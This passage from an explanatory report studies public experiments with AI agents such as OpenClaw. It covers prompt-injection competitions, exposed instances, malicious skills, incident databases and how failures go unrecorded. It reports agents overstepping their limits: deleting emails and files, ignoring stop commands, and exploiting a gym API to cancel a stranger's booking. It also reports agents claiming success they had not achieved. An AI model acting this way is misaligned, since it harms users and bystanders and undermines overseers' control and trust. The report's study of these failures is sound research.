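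The team recorded every message, tool call and result in each run. A second model then judged whether each run was safe, and people who reviewed the same records reached identical verdicts. Overall, 58.9% of runs were safe, but the share varied widely by type of failure.

| Type of failure the case probes | Share of runs judged safe |
|---|---|
| Made-up facts or tool results | 100% |
| Waste, or harm to others, in routine work | 75% |
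| Misleading the user about what happened | 71% |
| Prompt injection and other manipulation | 57% |
| Surprising actions in pursuit of a broad goal | 50% |
| Acting on a misreading of the request | 0% |

In every ambiguous case the agent should have asked for the missing details, but it filled them in itself and went ahead, for example by deleting files or overwriting settings. A broad goal could be just as risky. When told only to "Protect the environment", the agent deleted part of its own workspace, perhaps because it took "environment" to mean its computing environment. When asked to summarise an empty document, it wrote a memo that began "Based on the document".

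A fixed list of cases can produce rates, which open probing cannot. Anyone can also rerun the cases after an upgrade to see whether the rates have changed. But the rates are rough. Each type has fewer than six cases on average, so one case can shift a rate by about 17 points.

Even the perfect score is weak evidence. The team tested more than 50 variations of its six tasks on made-up facts and found no failures. If those were independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. But they were variations on only six tasks, and if one task in ten could trigger the failure, a set of six would miss it more than half the time. Hu and colleagues partly attribute the good result to how simple and explicit the tasks were.

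In both studies, agents reported success they had not achieved and destroyed things unnecessarily. The other failures differed. None of the audit's six types covers plain requests from people with no authority over the agent, or two agents that keep each other busy. The audit got a clear result on vague instructions, which the twenty researchers never tested systematically. Some of the difference may come from the models, since the studies had none in common.

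It makes sense to use open probing first, to find failures that nobody had listed, and then a fixed set of cases, to measure how often each failure happens and whether a repair worked.

### Could recruited testers do the same job?

Someone could accept all of this and still object to public experimentation. Twenty recruited researchers found most of these failures on isolated machines, so a company could recruit more people, give them simulated accounts, and get the crowd's variety without putting bystanders at risk.

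Public red-teaming competitions, in which outsiders attack a system for prizes so that its makers can learn from the results, show how many failures a large group of users can find. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one that the security company Gray Swan AI held in March and April 2025, with sponsors that included the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, using 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. Per user session, the success rate averaged 12.7% overall and 27.1% for prompt injection. Every model broke its rules in every type of test. The organisers then replayed a selection of the successful attacks on 19 models. With one attack per test, the models failed between 20% and 60% of the tests, and with ten, most models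 failed nearly all of them.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Gray Swan competition, this one on prompt injection alone. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attempt counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it, so an operator would easily miss these failures.

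*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports on a smaller ten-day contest in September 2025, with 217 active players and eleven challenges. About 98% solved the first challenge and about 34% solved the last. If those players are typical, a single tester would probably miss the weakness in the last challenge, but a panel of five would have about an 87% chance of including someone who finds it.

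The first competition had 60 times the 30,000 runs in the earlier example, so recruited testing can be large enough. It also has other advantages over public experimentation. The organisers record every attempt, so they know how many attempts the failures came from, and no real person loses money or files. Some of the models in the first competition had not yet been released, so their developers could learn of weaknesses before any user met them. After the second competition, the organisers gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models, and gave the full data to government institutes in Britain and the United States.

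It is less certain that larger crowds find more varied failures. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in line with attempts, but their total includes successes that reuse the same idea. A few skilled people had an outsized effect. Four of the five families of attack that carried over most widely between scenarios each came from a single participant. Much of the benefit of a large crowd may be that it is more likely to include such people.

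The results for the 13 models were not independent, because attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Chance also affected the results, since an attack that had worked once did not always work again on the same model. People made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, and no attack succeeded in 24 of those scenarios. If they spread their attempts evenly, at roughly 320 per scenario, the true success rate there could still be nearly 1%.

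A larger problem is that the organisers choose the scenarios. Participants can vary their wording endlessly, but only within the 41 or 44 scenarios and the goals they are given. If a failure can occur in only one situation in 1,000, there is about a 4% chance that at least one of 44 scenarios includes it, and more attempts at the same scenarios will not raise that chance. The prizes also reward people for reaching the listed goals, so participants have little reason to report other failures.

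In the second competition, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time when agents used simulated tools but 2.5% of the time in coding, where the organisers had built scenarios from real transcripts. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the greater realism of the coding scenarios explains the gap. Participants could also see the whole conversation before they attacked, which real attackers usually can't do, so the organisers treat their rates as an upper bound on how often a single attack would succeed.

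Recruits can be ordinary users rather than attackers or specialists. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a US exercise in late 2024, open to the general public, in which 457 people enrolled to try to break the safeguards of three language models. A company could instead ask a similar group to use agents for ordinary work on prepared accounts. If each person brought one new situation and tried it many times, 457 people would have about a 37% chance of finding the one-in-1,000 failure, and about 3,000 people would have a 95% chance. 3,000 testers is not many for a company that spends billions on training. Making 3,000 accounts that really differ would be harder than recruiting the testers, because files that testers make up are likely to be tidier than the ones people accumulate over ten years.

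Realistic tests are also hard to run without involving bystanders. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran on isolated machines, but they had working email and access to Moltbook, a public website for agents. Ash published researchers' names without their consent, and its false accusation reached people who wrote back to ask what was going on. The researchers could have prevented this by cutting off the agents' outside access, but then they would not have learned how the agents treat other people.

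A company gains little by leaving the public to find deliberate attacks, because competitions supply more than enough attempts, with better records and less harm. The public is better at finding accidents that happen during ordinary use, when files, settings and requests combine in ways no organiser would think to set up. The most useful discoveries from public experimentation are therefore likely to be these accidents.

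## What public agent experiments have revealed since 2023

The public has experimented with agents on a large scale twice, in the spring of 2023 and since the beginning of 2026. The 2023 agents rarely got far enough to do damage, so most of the evidence about real failures comes from OpenClaw.

### AutoGPT, BabyAGI and ChaosGPT

Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT on March 30, 2023, and Yohei Nakajima released a much smaller scaffold, BabyAGI, three days later. According to *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, a Latent Space newsletter article published in the following weeks, both programs called existing models such as GPT-4 in a loop that could in principle run forever.

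Richards demonstrated an AI meant to set up and run businesses to increase its user's net worth. Nakajima told his program to start and grow a mobile AI startup. ChaosGPT, the version of AutoGPT instructed to destroy humanity, produced text consistent with that goal but had practically no chance of achieving it.

BabyAGI's first version had fewer than 150 lines of code, so it is easy to understand. It kept a list of tasks and called a language model to carry out the first one, using notes stored earlier. It then called the model to write new tasks based on the result, called it again to reorder the list, and repeated the cycle. AutoGPT had about 7,300 lines and many more tools, which let it copy code repositories, start other agents, send tweets and generate images.

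Both designs depended on the model at every step. Latent Space expected the model to invent some tasks and leave out others, and noted that researchers had already singled out planning as a weakness of GPT-4. It also quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who pointed out that models are unaware of their own limits, such as how much text they can take in at once. Errors also compound over a long job. If each step goes right 95% of the time and one error ruins everything after it, a 20-step job succeeds about 36% of the time and a 100-step job about 0.6% of the time. Starting a company takes far more than 100 steps. These figures are only illustrative, because real agents sometimes recover from errors.

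Because these agents achieved so little, they left few incidents to learn from. The useful warnings came from people who considered what would happen if the design worked. AutoGPT asked its user to approve each step by default, but it also had a "continuous mode" that skipped approval, which the newsletter Latent Space called "very likely to go wrong". It also warned about prompt injection, destructive actions and the difficulty of knowing which humans an agent should put first. All of these were still problems in 2026, and the default had become less cautious, since OpenClaw runs shell commands without asking.

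In one reassuring result, BabyAGI refused a prompt to turn the world into paperclips, the standard example of a harmless-sounding goal that a powerful AI could pursue to catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, noted the refusal with approval. It almost certainly came from the model's training, because nothing in BabyAGI's small scaffold would have produced it.

The 2023 experiments gave little hint of how much trouble would come from the software around an agent, such as add-ons written by strangers or control panels open to the internet. They also couldn't show what a competent agent does when it finds a flaw in someone else's system. ChaosGPT drew attention to agents with evil goals, but in 2026 an agent harmed a stranger while pursuing the ordinary goal of booking a gym class.

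### OpenClaw's growth and the message flood

Xakep, a Russian security magazine, calls OpenClaw the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history. It had more than a quarter of a million stars by February 2026, when its creator, Steinberger, announced that he was joining OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and stay open source. Steinberger says he built it in a few weeks by "vibe coding", or describing the software in plain language and letting a model write the code. He did little testing and gave little thought to security.

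Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, began using the agent OpenClaw at the end of January 2026 to send him a news digest every morning at 5:30. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also spammed random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026).

It is unclear which model Boyd used and why it kept sending messages. A reply loop like the ones in *Agents of Chaos* is plausible, but without the transcript, the fault could just as well lie in the connection to iMessage. The case better illustrates how an agent's permissions determine how much harm a malfunction can do. While the agent could write only to Boyd's inbox, a malfunction would have annoyed only him, but one more permission allowed it to bother people who had never heard of OpenClaw.

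### Summer Yue's inbox

As a director of alignment at Meta, Summer Yue understood the risks of AI agents better than most operators. She had connected an OpenClaw agent to her inbox and told it to get her approval before acting, but it began deleting emails without asking. It continued even though she repeatedly told it to stop, and she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it to shut it down. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) dates the event to February 23, 2026.

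Yue blamed context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text in each call. When a conversation outgrows the limit, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary, and anything the summary leaves out is no longer in the model's context. Yue said compaction removed her instruction to ask first. Nothing then prevented the agent from acting on her emails without permission, because she had not backed the instruction with an enforceable limit.

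This failure is hard to catch in testing. An agent that sorts 20 emails may never reach the limit, so it will follow the rule every time. An agent that sorts thousands will reach the limit, possibly several times, and each compaction is another chance to lose the rule. The agent is therefore most likely to lose the rule during the largest jobs, where a mistake does the most damage.

Compaction doesn't explain why the agent didn't act on Yue's commands to stop, since those were recent. Her messages may have waited in a queue until the run finished. If so, this was a separate fault in the scaffold and arguably a worse one, because an operator needs the stop command most when other safeguards have failed.

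The extent of the damage is also uncertain. The AI Incident Database says the agent tried to delete emails, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* says it deleted hundreds. An AI system wrote the OECD's summary from news articles, so it deserves less weight. Neither entry names the model. OpenClaw used Anthropic's Claude Opus by default, according to Xakep, but Yue could have chosen another model.

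### Instances that strangers could reach

OpenClaw runs a small server on the operator's machine, with a control panel that she opens in her browser. If the panel is reachable from the internet without a password, a stranger can read her messages, copy her passwords and give the agent orders.

Xakep credits one of the first warnings to Jamieson O'Reilly of the security company Dvuln. He checked several dozen OpenClaw instances by hand and found eight with no protection. OpenClaw trusted any connection that seemed to come from the operator's own machine. Some operators ran it behind a reverse proxy, a server that passes on outside requests, and with the wrong settings every request from the internet looked local. On one panel, O'Reilly found the link for pairing a new device with the operator's account on the messaging app Signal. Anyone who opened it on a phone could have gained full access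 to the account.

Other companies scanned the internet for exposed instances, and their totals vary widely. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) counted 21,639 on January 31 by searching for the titles of OpenClaw's control pages. *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, by João Cruz of the security company Bitsight, reports more than 30,000 observed between January 27 and February 8. SecurityScorecard, another security company, found 40,214 on 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. By May, Xakep was citing a SecurityScorecard total of more than 780,000. The blog longform.social says that Censys counted only 63,070 on March 31 and attributes such gaps to differences in timing and method. Censys's count nearly tripled in two months, so the growth was probably real, but the largest totals need caution.

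These figures don't measure how many agents a stranger could take over. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* (2026) notes that most exposed instances still required an authentication token. Modat's *Moltbot Unmasked* (2026) started from 1,487 machines that announced an OpenClaw service through mDNS, a protocol that devices use to find one another on a local network. Only 88 control panels, or about 6%, were publicly accessible when Modat checked on January 28. SecurityScorecard linked 549 of its 40,214 instances to earlier breach activity, but this doesn't prove that anyone broke in through OpenClaw. Its estimate of how many were vulnerable also varies by source. Infosecurity Magazine gives 63%, while SecurityScorecard's own post, *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, gives 35.4%.

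Responsibility depends partly on OpenClaw's default settings, which sources describe differently. Xakep says that OpenClaw accepted connections from the whole internet by default and blames its developers. Censys says that it accepted only local connections by default and that its documentation recommended a secure tunnel for remote access. Censys examined the software directly, so its account is probably more accurate, though the default may have differed between versions. If Censys is right, operators exposed themselves by ignoring the instructions. But operators who kept the panel local weren't entirely safe either. In late February, the security company Oasis Security described a flaw that let a malicious website in the operator's browser connect to OpenClaw on the same machine, guess its password and take control.

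SecurityScorecard concluded that the immediate risk came from access and exposed infrastructure, not from the agents' autonomy. The model hardly matters here, since a badly configured database would have exposed its owner in the same way. Security companies had been finding such databases for years.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

According to Xakep, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish to ClawHub, the public registry from which operators install skills. The security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills there, and its *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reported that 341 of them, about 12%, were malicious. An OpenClaw agent called Alex narrates the post, but the researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding. By February 16, the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills. The malicious share had fallen to under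 8%, but the number of malicious skills had more than doubled to 824.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites a higher figure of about 17% from Bitdefender, based on skills from the first few weeks. The two companies may have examined different sets of skills or used different criteria.

Koi attributed 335 of the first 341 malicious skills to a single campaign. A typical skill looked like a useful tool, such as a YouTube summariser or a cryptocurrency wallet tracker, but its instructions required the user to install another program first. On a Mac, that program was Atomic Stealer, which copies saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals rent it on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. On Windows, it was a program that recorded keystrokes, inside a password-protected archive that antivirus software couldn't open. The other six skills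 used different methods. Two had working code with a command hidden around line 180 that gave the attacker control of the machine when someone ran an ordinary search. Another posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside website.

Koi counted skills rather than victims, so its figures don't show how many operators lost money. Although it sells protection against this kind of attack, it published the names of the skills it found, so others could check its work.

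Attackers had done the same thing on registries of ordinary code, such as npm and PyPI, and Koi says the pattern is always the same. Attackers gain more when the target is an agent, however. Unit 42 notes that nothing isolates a skill from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through any account the agent is logged in to.

### A prompt injection challenge

One public experiment directly tested prompt injection, the danger Mowshowitz had stressed in 2023. Fernando Irarrázaval set up an OpenClaw agent with a secret file and invited people to extract the secret by email. Willison (2026) reports that about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and none succeeded. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had written rules never to reveal credentials or follow commands in emails. Irarrázaval spent $500 on model calls, and Google suspended his account because so many emails arrived at once.

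If the attempts were independent, the true success rate for that set-up would probably be below 0.05%. Attackers in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 about 0.5% of the time, which would give 30 successes in 6,000 attempts. The newer model, the written rules or the attackers' limited view could each explain the difference, since people sending emails, unlike the competitors, could not see the whole conversation. The challenge also tested only one secret and one route of attack. Still, this public experiment made an agent look safer than expected, and its results included the number of failed attempts, which news reports of accidents almost never give.

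### The gym booking

The gym case became widely known on August 10, 2026, when ABC News in Australia reported it and other outlets followed, including Engadget with *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* (2026) dates the incident to April 30. The operator, an Australian software developer named Andrew Bird, had already described it in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, written the week Anthropic announced Mythos, a more capable model.

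Bird had given his agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, permission to book classes for him. While doing this, it discovered that the booking company's API, the interface programs use to access its system, did not properly check who was allowed to do what. The agent could book classes months before they were supposed to open. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026), Bird was fourth on the waiting list for a class and asked whether the agent could move him higher. It cancelled the place of the person at the top, which moved Bird up to third.

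Bird had not told the agent to cancel anyone's place. According to The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*, the agent described the cancellation as a test of whether the system would allow it. When Bird told it to undo the change, it said it couldn't. He then had it draft an email warning the company about the flaw. The agent had treated a question as permission to experiment on a real person's booking. Hu and colleagues had found a similar weakness with ambiguous requests.

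Bird's own post is less complete than the later reports. It says that the agent could cancel other people's reservations, but not that it had done so. Anyone who relied on this first account would have learned of a security flaw, but not that someone had been harmed.

The security company Aikido tried to reproduce the case, and TechRepublic reported the results. Its researchers built an imitation gym with the same two flaws and ran an April version of OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 through ten conversations, without telling it to exploit a weakness. In nine of them the agent booked outside the permitted period, and in two it cancelled another user's reservation. With only ten runs, the true rate of cancellations could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Aikido left the model's extended reasoning turned off, and its researchers thought more reasoning would probably lead to more refusals.

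Both weaknesses were already known. A missing check on who owns a record is the top item on a 2023 list of API risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Anthropic had also warned about the model's weakness in the February 5 system card for Opus 4.6 (the safety report that accompanies a release). Anthropic wrote that the model could be "overly agentic" in coding and computer use, and might take risky actions without first asking permission. In Bird's case, this behaviour affected a stranger during a task involving a gym class.

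### Deletions in autumn 2026

In the best-documented later cases, agents deleted data, but it isn't clear that any of these cases counts as public experimentation. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes. He came back from lunch to find that it had deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. He recovered the files from Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The article doesn't mention a third-party scaffold, so he may have been using Anthropic's own product.

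In October, an agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, weeks before broadcast. The backup had failed, so the producers had to edit the season again from the raw footage. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that the broadcaster, TV4, disputes this and blames "the human factor". In April, a Claude agent had deleted a company's entire database in nine seconds after running into an obstacle.

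If companies' own products fail in the same way as hobbyists' agents, hobbyists aren't the only source of warnings about deletion. The warnings also haven't stopped the deletions, eight months after Yue ran to her Mac mini.

| Incident | Date | Model | Permissions | What went wrong | Who was harmed | Who made it public | Known before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT, BabyAGI, ChaosGPT | Spring 2023 | GPT-4 and others | Web and other tools; AutoGPT asked for approval by default | Errors built up over long tasks | No known victims | Their makers and users | Yes, planning was a known weakness |
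| Message flood | January 2026 | Unclear | iMessage | Agent kept sending messages, cause unclear | Boyd, his wife, random contacts | Boyd, through Bloomberg Law | Yes, if it was a loop |
| Yue's inbox | February 2026 | Unclear | Email | Scaffold dropped the instruction to ask first; agent ignored stop commands | Yue | Yue | In part |
| Exposed instances | From January 2026 | Any | Whatever the operator had granted | Control panels reachable from the internet, some without a password | Operators | Security researchers, including Censys | Yes |
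| Malicious skills | From January 2026 | Any | Whatever the operator had granted | Skills installed malware or stole credentials | Operators, number unknown | Security researchers, including Koi | Yes |
| Gym booking | Spring 2026, in the press in August | Claude Opus 4.6 | Booking classes for the operator | Agent used missing checks in the booking system | Another gym member | Bird, later ABC News | Yes, but not in this setting |
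| Baude's notes | Autumn 2026 | Claude, version unclear | His files | Agent deleted files by mistake | Baude, who recovered them | Baude | Yes |
| Swedish television show | October 2026 | Unclear | Production server | Agent reportedly deleted the finished season; backup failed | Producers | Swedish press | Yes |

### Steinberger's defence and his critics

According to Xakep, Steinberger first responded to the malicious skills by saying that nobody could check so many submissions and that users were responsible for their own security. He then let users report suspicious skills, and after more pressure the project began to scan every upload. Cruz notes that even Steinberger, who created the software, said it wasn't safe for everyone.

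This amounts to a defence based on consent. People who know that software is unfinished may choose to run it, and in doing so they accept the risk that it deletes their email. The defence works fairly well for Yue, who knew what she was testing, but not for Boyd's contacts or the gym member who lost a place on the waiting list, because they hadn't agreed to anything. The defence also leaves open whether early release makes later agents safer.

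Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made that argument better than Steinberger did. In *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, Goldman (2026) reports his view that it was good for hobbyists to try OpenClaw first, because people would learn a great deal from their experience before any business used it. Shea-Blymyer thought it could also show why different models behave as they do. But he called the security concerns "pretty classic" and advised ordinary users to stay away unless they wanted to be the subject of security research. These views are in some tension, since the lessons depend on people ignoring his advice.

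His argument also assumes that businesses wait before adopting such a system. Ben Seri, of the security company Zafran Security, told Goldman that they would adopt it much more slowly than individuals. But according to Xakep, many of the exposed instances that SecurityScorecard found had corporate internet addresses, so employees had apparently not waited for their companies to decide. If so, hobbyist and business use overlapped, and businesses had less time to learn from hobbyists than Shea-Blymyer hoped.

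The critics mostly objected that security came too late. Boyd called OpenClaw a "half-baked rudimentary piece of software". Koi argued that a new ecosystem needs security tools before it becomes popular, because manual review can't keep up with more than 2,000 skills. This is a good reply to Steinberger. Checking every submission was impossible only because he had opened the registry to everyone before he had a way to check.

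In *Why Trying to Secure OpenClaw is Ridiculous*, Dania Durnas, who writes for Aikido, advises people not to use OpenClaw at all, because without its dangerous permissions it is just "ChatGPT with extra steps". Aikido sells security software and has an interest in alarming people, as do most of the companies that counted instances and skills. But Bird, the operator with the most reason to complain about his agent, partly agrees with her. He writes that the permissions that made his agent useful also gave it room to do harm, though he still thinks they are worth granting.

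### How much was new

Three of the five OpenClaw incidents mainly confirmed what specialists already knew. Security companies had seen exposed control panels and malicious add-ons many times, and the message flood, if it was a loop, was the kind of failure that AutoGPT's approval step was meant to prevent. The scans were still useful because they showed how common the exposure was. But the people who built and ran OpenClaw hadn't acted on earlier descriptions of these risks.

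Yue's case arguably added the most new knowledge. It showed that a safety rule can be lost in practice when an agent's context is summarized, even during the job the rule was meant to govern. In 2023 people already knew that a model's context is limited, and they could have predicted that a summary might omit a safety rule. The case also suggests a specific fix, which is to put the approval requirement in the scaffold's settings, where compaction can't remove it.

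The gym case is harder to classify. Anthropic had already described the model's tendency to overreach, and OWASP had described the flaw that left the system badly protected. Bird added an example of the two combining during an everyday errand, with consequences for someone else. One of the five incidents revealed something new, or two on a more generous count. Both were accidents that a single operator ran into during an ordinary task, which is where the earlier calculation about variety suggested the public would be most useful. The security companies found the exposed instances and malicious skills by scanning, and they would have found the same flaws with far fewer people at risk.

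## Which failures are noticed and recorded

Boyd's message flood, Yue's inbox and the gym booking became public because each operator was willing to describe an embarrassing mistake and a journalist wrote it up. Other operators presumably had accidents too. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe a six-stage funnel from a harm to an entry in a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system caused it, keep a record and report it. The people or software behind the database then have to find the report, and the case has to meet their definition of an incident.

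### Between the operator and the press

An operator often learns what her agent did from the agent's own summary, which can be false, as both Shapira and colleagues and Hu and colleagues found. If she checks little of the work herself, the failures she notices depend mostly on how accurately the agent reports them. Suppose she checks a random 5% of the work and otherwise believes the summaries. If the agent accurately reports 90% of its failures, she will learn of about 90% of them. If it reports only 10%, she will learn of fewer than 15%.

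An operator is also likely to check her agent's work less over time. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "calibration debt" for the gap left when months of satisfactory results raise a user's trust faster than the system has earned it. They also argue that the most consequential failures are often plausible ones, which look so much like ordinary work that people get used to them. For example, an operator might never find out that her agent politely declined an invitation she wanted to accept, though she would easily notice a deleted inbox. The paper is a perspective article with no measurements, so it gives a reason to expect unnoticed failures but no estimate of how many there are.

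Automated monitors could notice some failures. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends monitors that follow an agent as it works and either stop it or alert a human when something looks wrong. It gives priority to actions that can't be undone, such as deleting data, sending messages and moving money. A badly tuned monitor either sends the operator too many alerts or misses the important failure. Monitoring can also cost about as much as running the agent, which a bank might accept but a hobbyist who pays for her own model calls has little reason to.

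An operator who finds the damage may not blame the agent, since a missing file could be her own mistake or a fault in her backup software. If she does blame it, she may still have good reasons not to report it. The transcript contains her private messages, and she may have installed the agent on a work computer without permission. If the agent broke into someone else's system, she also has a legal reason to say nothing. Bird was unusually open, but even he left the cancelled booking out of his first account.

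Journalists then choose the surprising stories. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to capture sudden, dramatic harms that clearly involve AI and happen to articulate, English-speaking people, and to miss slow or diffuse harms, especially when the people affected have few resources. Yue's case made a good headline because she is a director of alignment who couldn't stop her own agent. The same accident in the inbox of a retired teacher in Porto would probably have gone unreported.

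### Adding a reporting rate to the formula

The earlier formula for the chance of seeing a rare failure assumed that somebody notices every one. Let ρ be the share of failures that reach a public record. Each run then produces a recorded failure with probability *p*ρ, so the chance of at least one record after *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*ρ)ⁿ

After about 3/(*p*ρ) runs, there is a 95% chance that the failure has been recorded at least once. The table uses the earlier example of an agent that deletes a wanted folder once in 10,000 runs.

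| Share of failures recorded | Runs for a 95% chance of one record | Folders deleted by then, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30,000 | 3 |
| 10% | 300,000 | 30 |
| 1% | 3,000,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 30,000,000 | 3,000 |

The share of failures that get recorded could be 1% without anyone being especially careless. This would happen if half of operators noticed the loss, half of those blamed the agent, a fifth of those said so in public, and a journalist or database contributor recorded a fifth of their accounts. These shares are invented, and the real ones could be much higher or lower.

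If 1% of failures are reported, a thousand operators running one job a day would need more than eight years to produce the 3,000,000 runs, but 100,000 operators would need a month. A popular scaffold could plausibly have that many operators, so supporters of public experimentation can fairly argue that a large crowd makes up for poor reporting. However, about 300 people would lose their folders for every three who reported it.

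More participants won't make the mix of failures in the record more accurate, however. Suppose that agents delete folders and send subtly wrong replies equally often, but 10% of the deletions become public and only 0.1% of the wrong replies do. The record will then contain 100 deletions for every wrong reply, no matter how many people take part. An engineer who used it to decide what to fix first would wrongly conclude that deletions are more common and concentrate on them. That might still be the right choice, since deletions do more harm.

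### How two databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, and human editors decide which ones describe an incident. When Mengesha and colleagues counted, it held 1,460 incidents. Named contributors, 123 in all, had sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, and an unknown number of anonymous contributors had sent the rest. Most contributors said they submit incidents after reading articles about them, though some use keyword alerts or searches. The editors describe the collection as representative of "public incidents", not of all known incidents.

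The contents of incident databases depend heavily on what a small group of people happens to read. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, point out that contributors submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that appear in the media, almost all from English-language coverage. They warn that such data usually reflect how people report more than how often things go wrong. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' financial filings, has the same limitation and notes that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

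The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that uses news articles and needs no contributors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the company Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could have. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the label that most of its articles received. Out of about 1,000 AI events a day, this process identifies around 10 incidents and hazards according to one figure on the OECD's page and 30 according to another. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, the monitor had recorded 9,218 incidents and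 5,312 hazards.

The monitor is automated, so it is fast and has far more entries, but it draws only on news outlets. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor captures a subset of incidents and is developing a way for people to submit cases directly. Until that is available, an operator's own account on a blog or forum can't enter the monitor unless a news outlet covers it. Bird published his account in the spring, but the story spread in the press only in August.

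Yue's case shows the delay in the other database, the AI Incident Database. Her agent began deleting emails on February 23, 2026, and the database's editors created the entry on June 18, 115 days later. The entry has one article attached, from Business Insider. The delay probably did little harm here, because anyone working on OpenClaw could have read about the incident in February. It matters more to researchers who count incidents by date, because their counts for the latest months will be too low.

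The two databases also count differently. The AI Incident Database groups later cases with the same causes, harms and system as "variants" of the first, so if 100 more operators lost their email as Yue did, the number of incidents need not rise. The OECD's software can instead count one event more than once. It collects articles about an event for four days, but coverage can last months, and later articles are likely to create a second incident.

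Entries also differ greatly in how many cases they represent. Mengesha and colleagues used the AI Incident Database to estimate how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, which they judged to represent two cases, and twelve for 2025, which they judged to represent between 10,014 and 110,025. Nine of the twelve described individual people or safety tests, so nearly all of the 2025 total must come from the other three, which were stories about large groups of users.

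### Why nobody can compute a failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the number of runs, and a database contains at best some of the failures. No public count of OpenClaw's runs seems to exist, since no central server collects data from its users. Model providers can count calls, but a single run may use anywhere from two calls to two thousand. Even the published totals of OpenClaw instances exposed to the internet, which are much easier to count than runs, differ by a factor of more than 30.

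Without the missing number, it is also impossible to put an upper bound on the failure rate. The earlier bound of 3/*n* after *n* clean runs holds only if the record contains every failure. If it contains only a share ρ of them, the bound becomes 3/(ρ*n*). Suppose operators have made 3,000,000 runs and the record contains no case of an agent emailing its operator's passwords to a stranger. If every case is recorded, the rate would be below one in a million. If 1% of cases are recorded, it could be as high as one in 10,000, and if 0.01% are, one in 100. For public experiments, both ρ and *n* are unknown, so the absence of reports gives no usable bound. The prompt injection challenge with 6,000 recorded attempts supports a stronger claim about safety than months without reports from a much larger number of operators.

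Some researchers try to work around incomplete recording by comparing trends. If *h* is the harm per use, *E* the amount of use and ρ the fraction of harms recorded, the number of recorded harms is roughly ρ*hE*. Mengesha and colleagues compare two periods, so ρ cancels out if it stays the same. If recorded harms double while use triples, harm per use has then fallen by a third. But if ρ halved over the same time, harm per use has risen by a third.

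Reporting of OpenClaw accidents probably changed over time, since runaway agents become less newsworthy as they become more familiar. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which attempts to build an index of incidents relative to usage for insurers, describes two opposing biases in the AI Incident Database, where public attention increases reporting and growing familiarity reduces it. It suggests that under-reporting probably dominates heavily. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible values span more than a factor of 100, which may well be right for hobbyists' agents.

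The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of AI events in the news. This could be because AI became safer, but it could equally be because journalists wrote more about investment and elections.

### What a good record would contain

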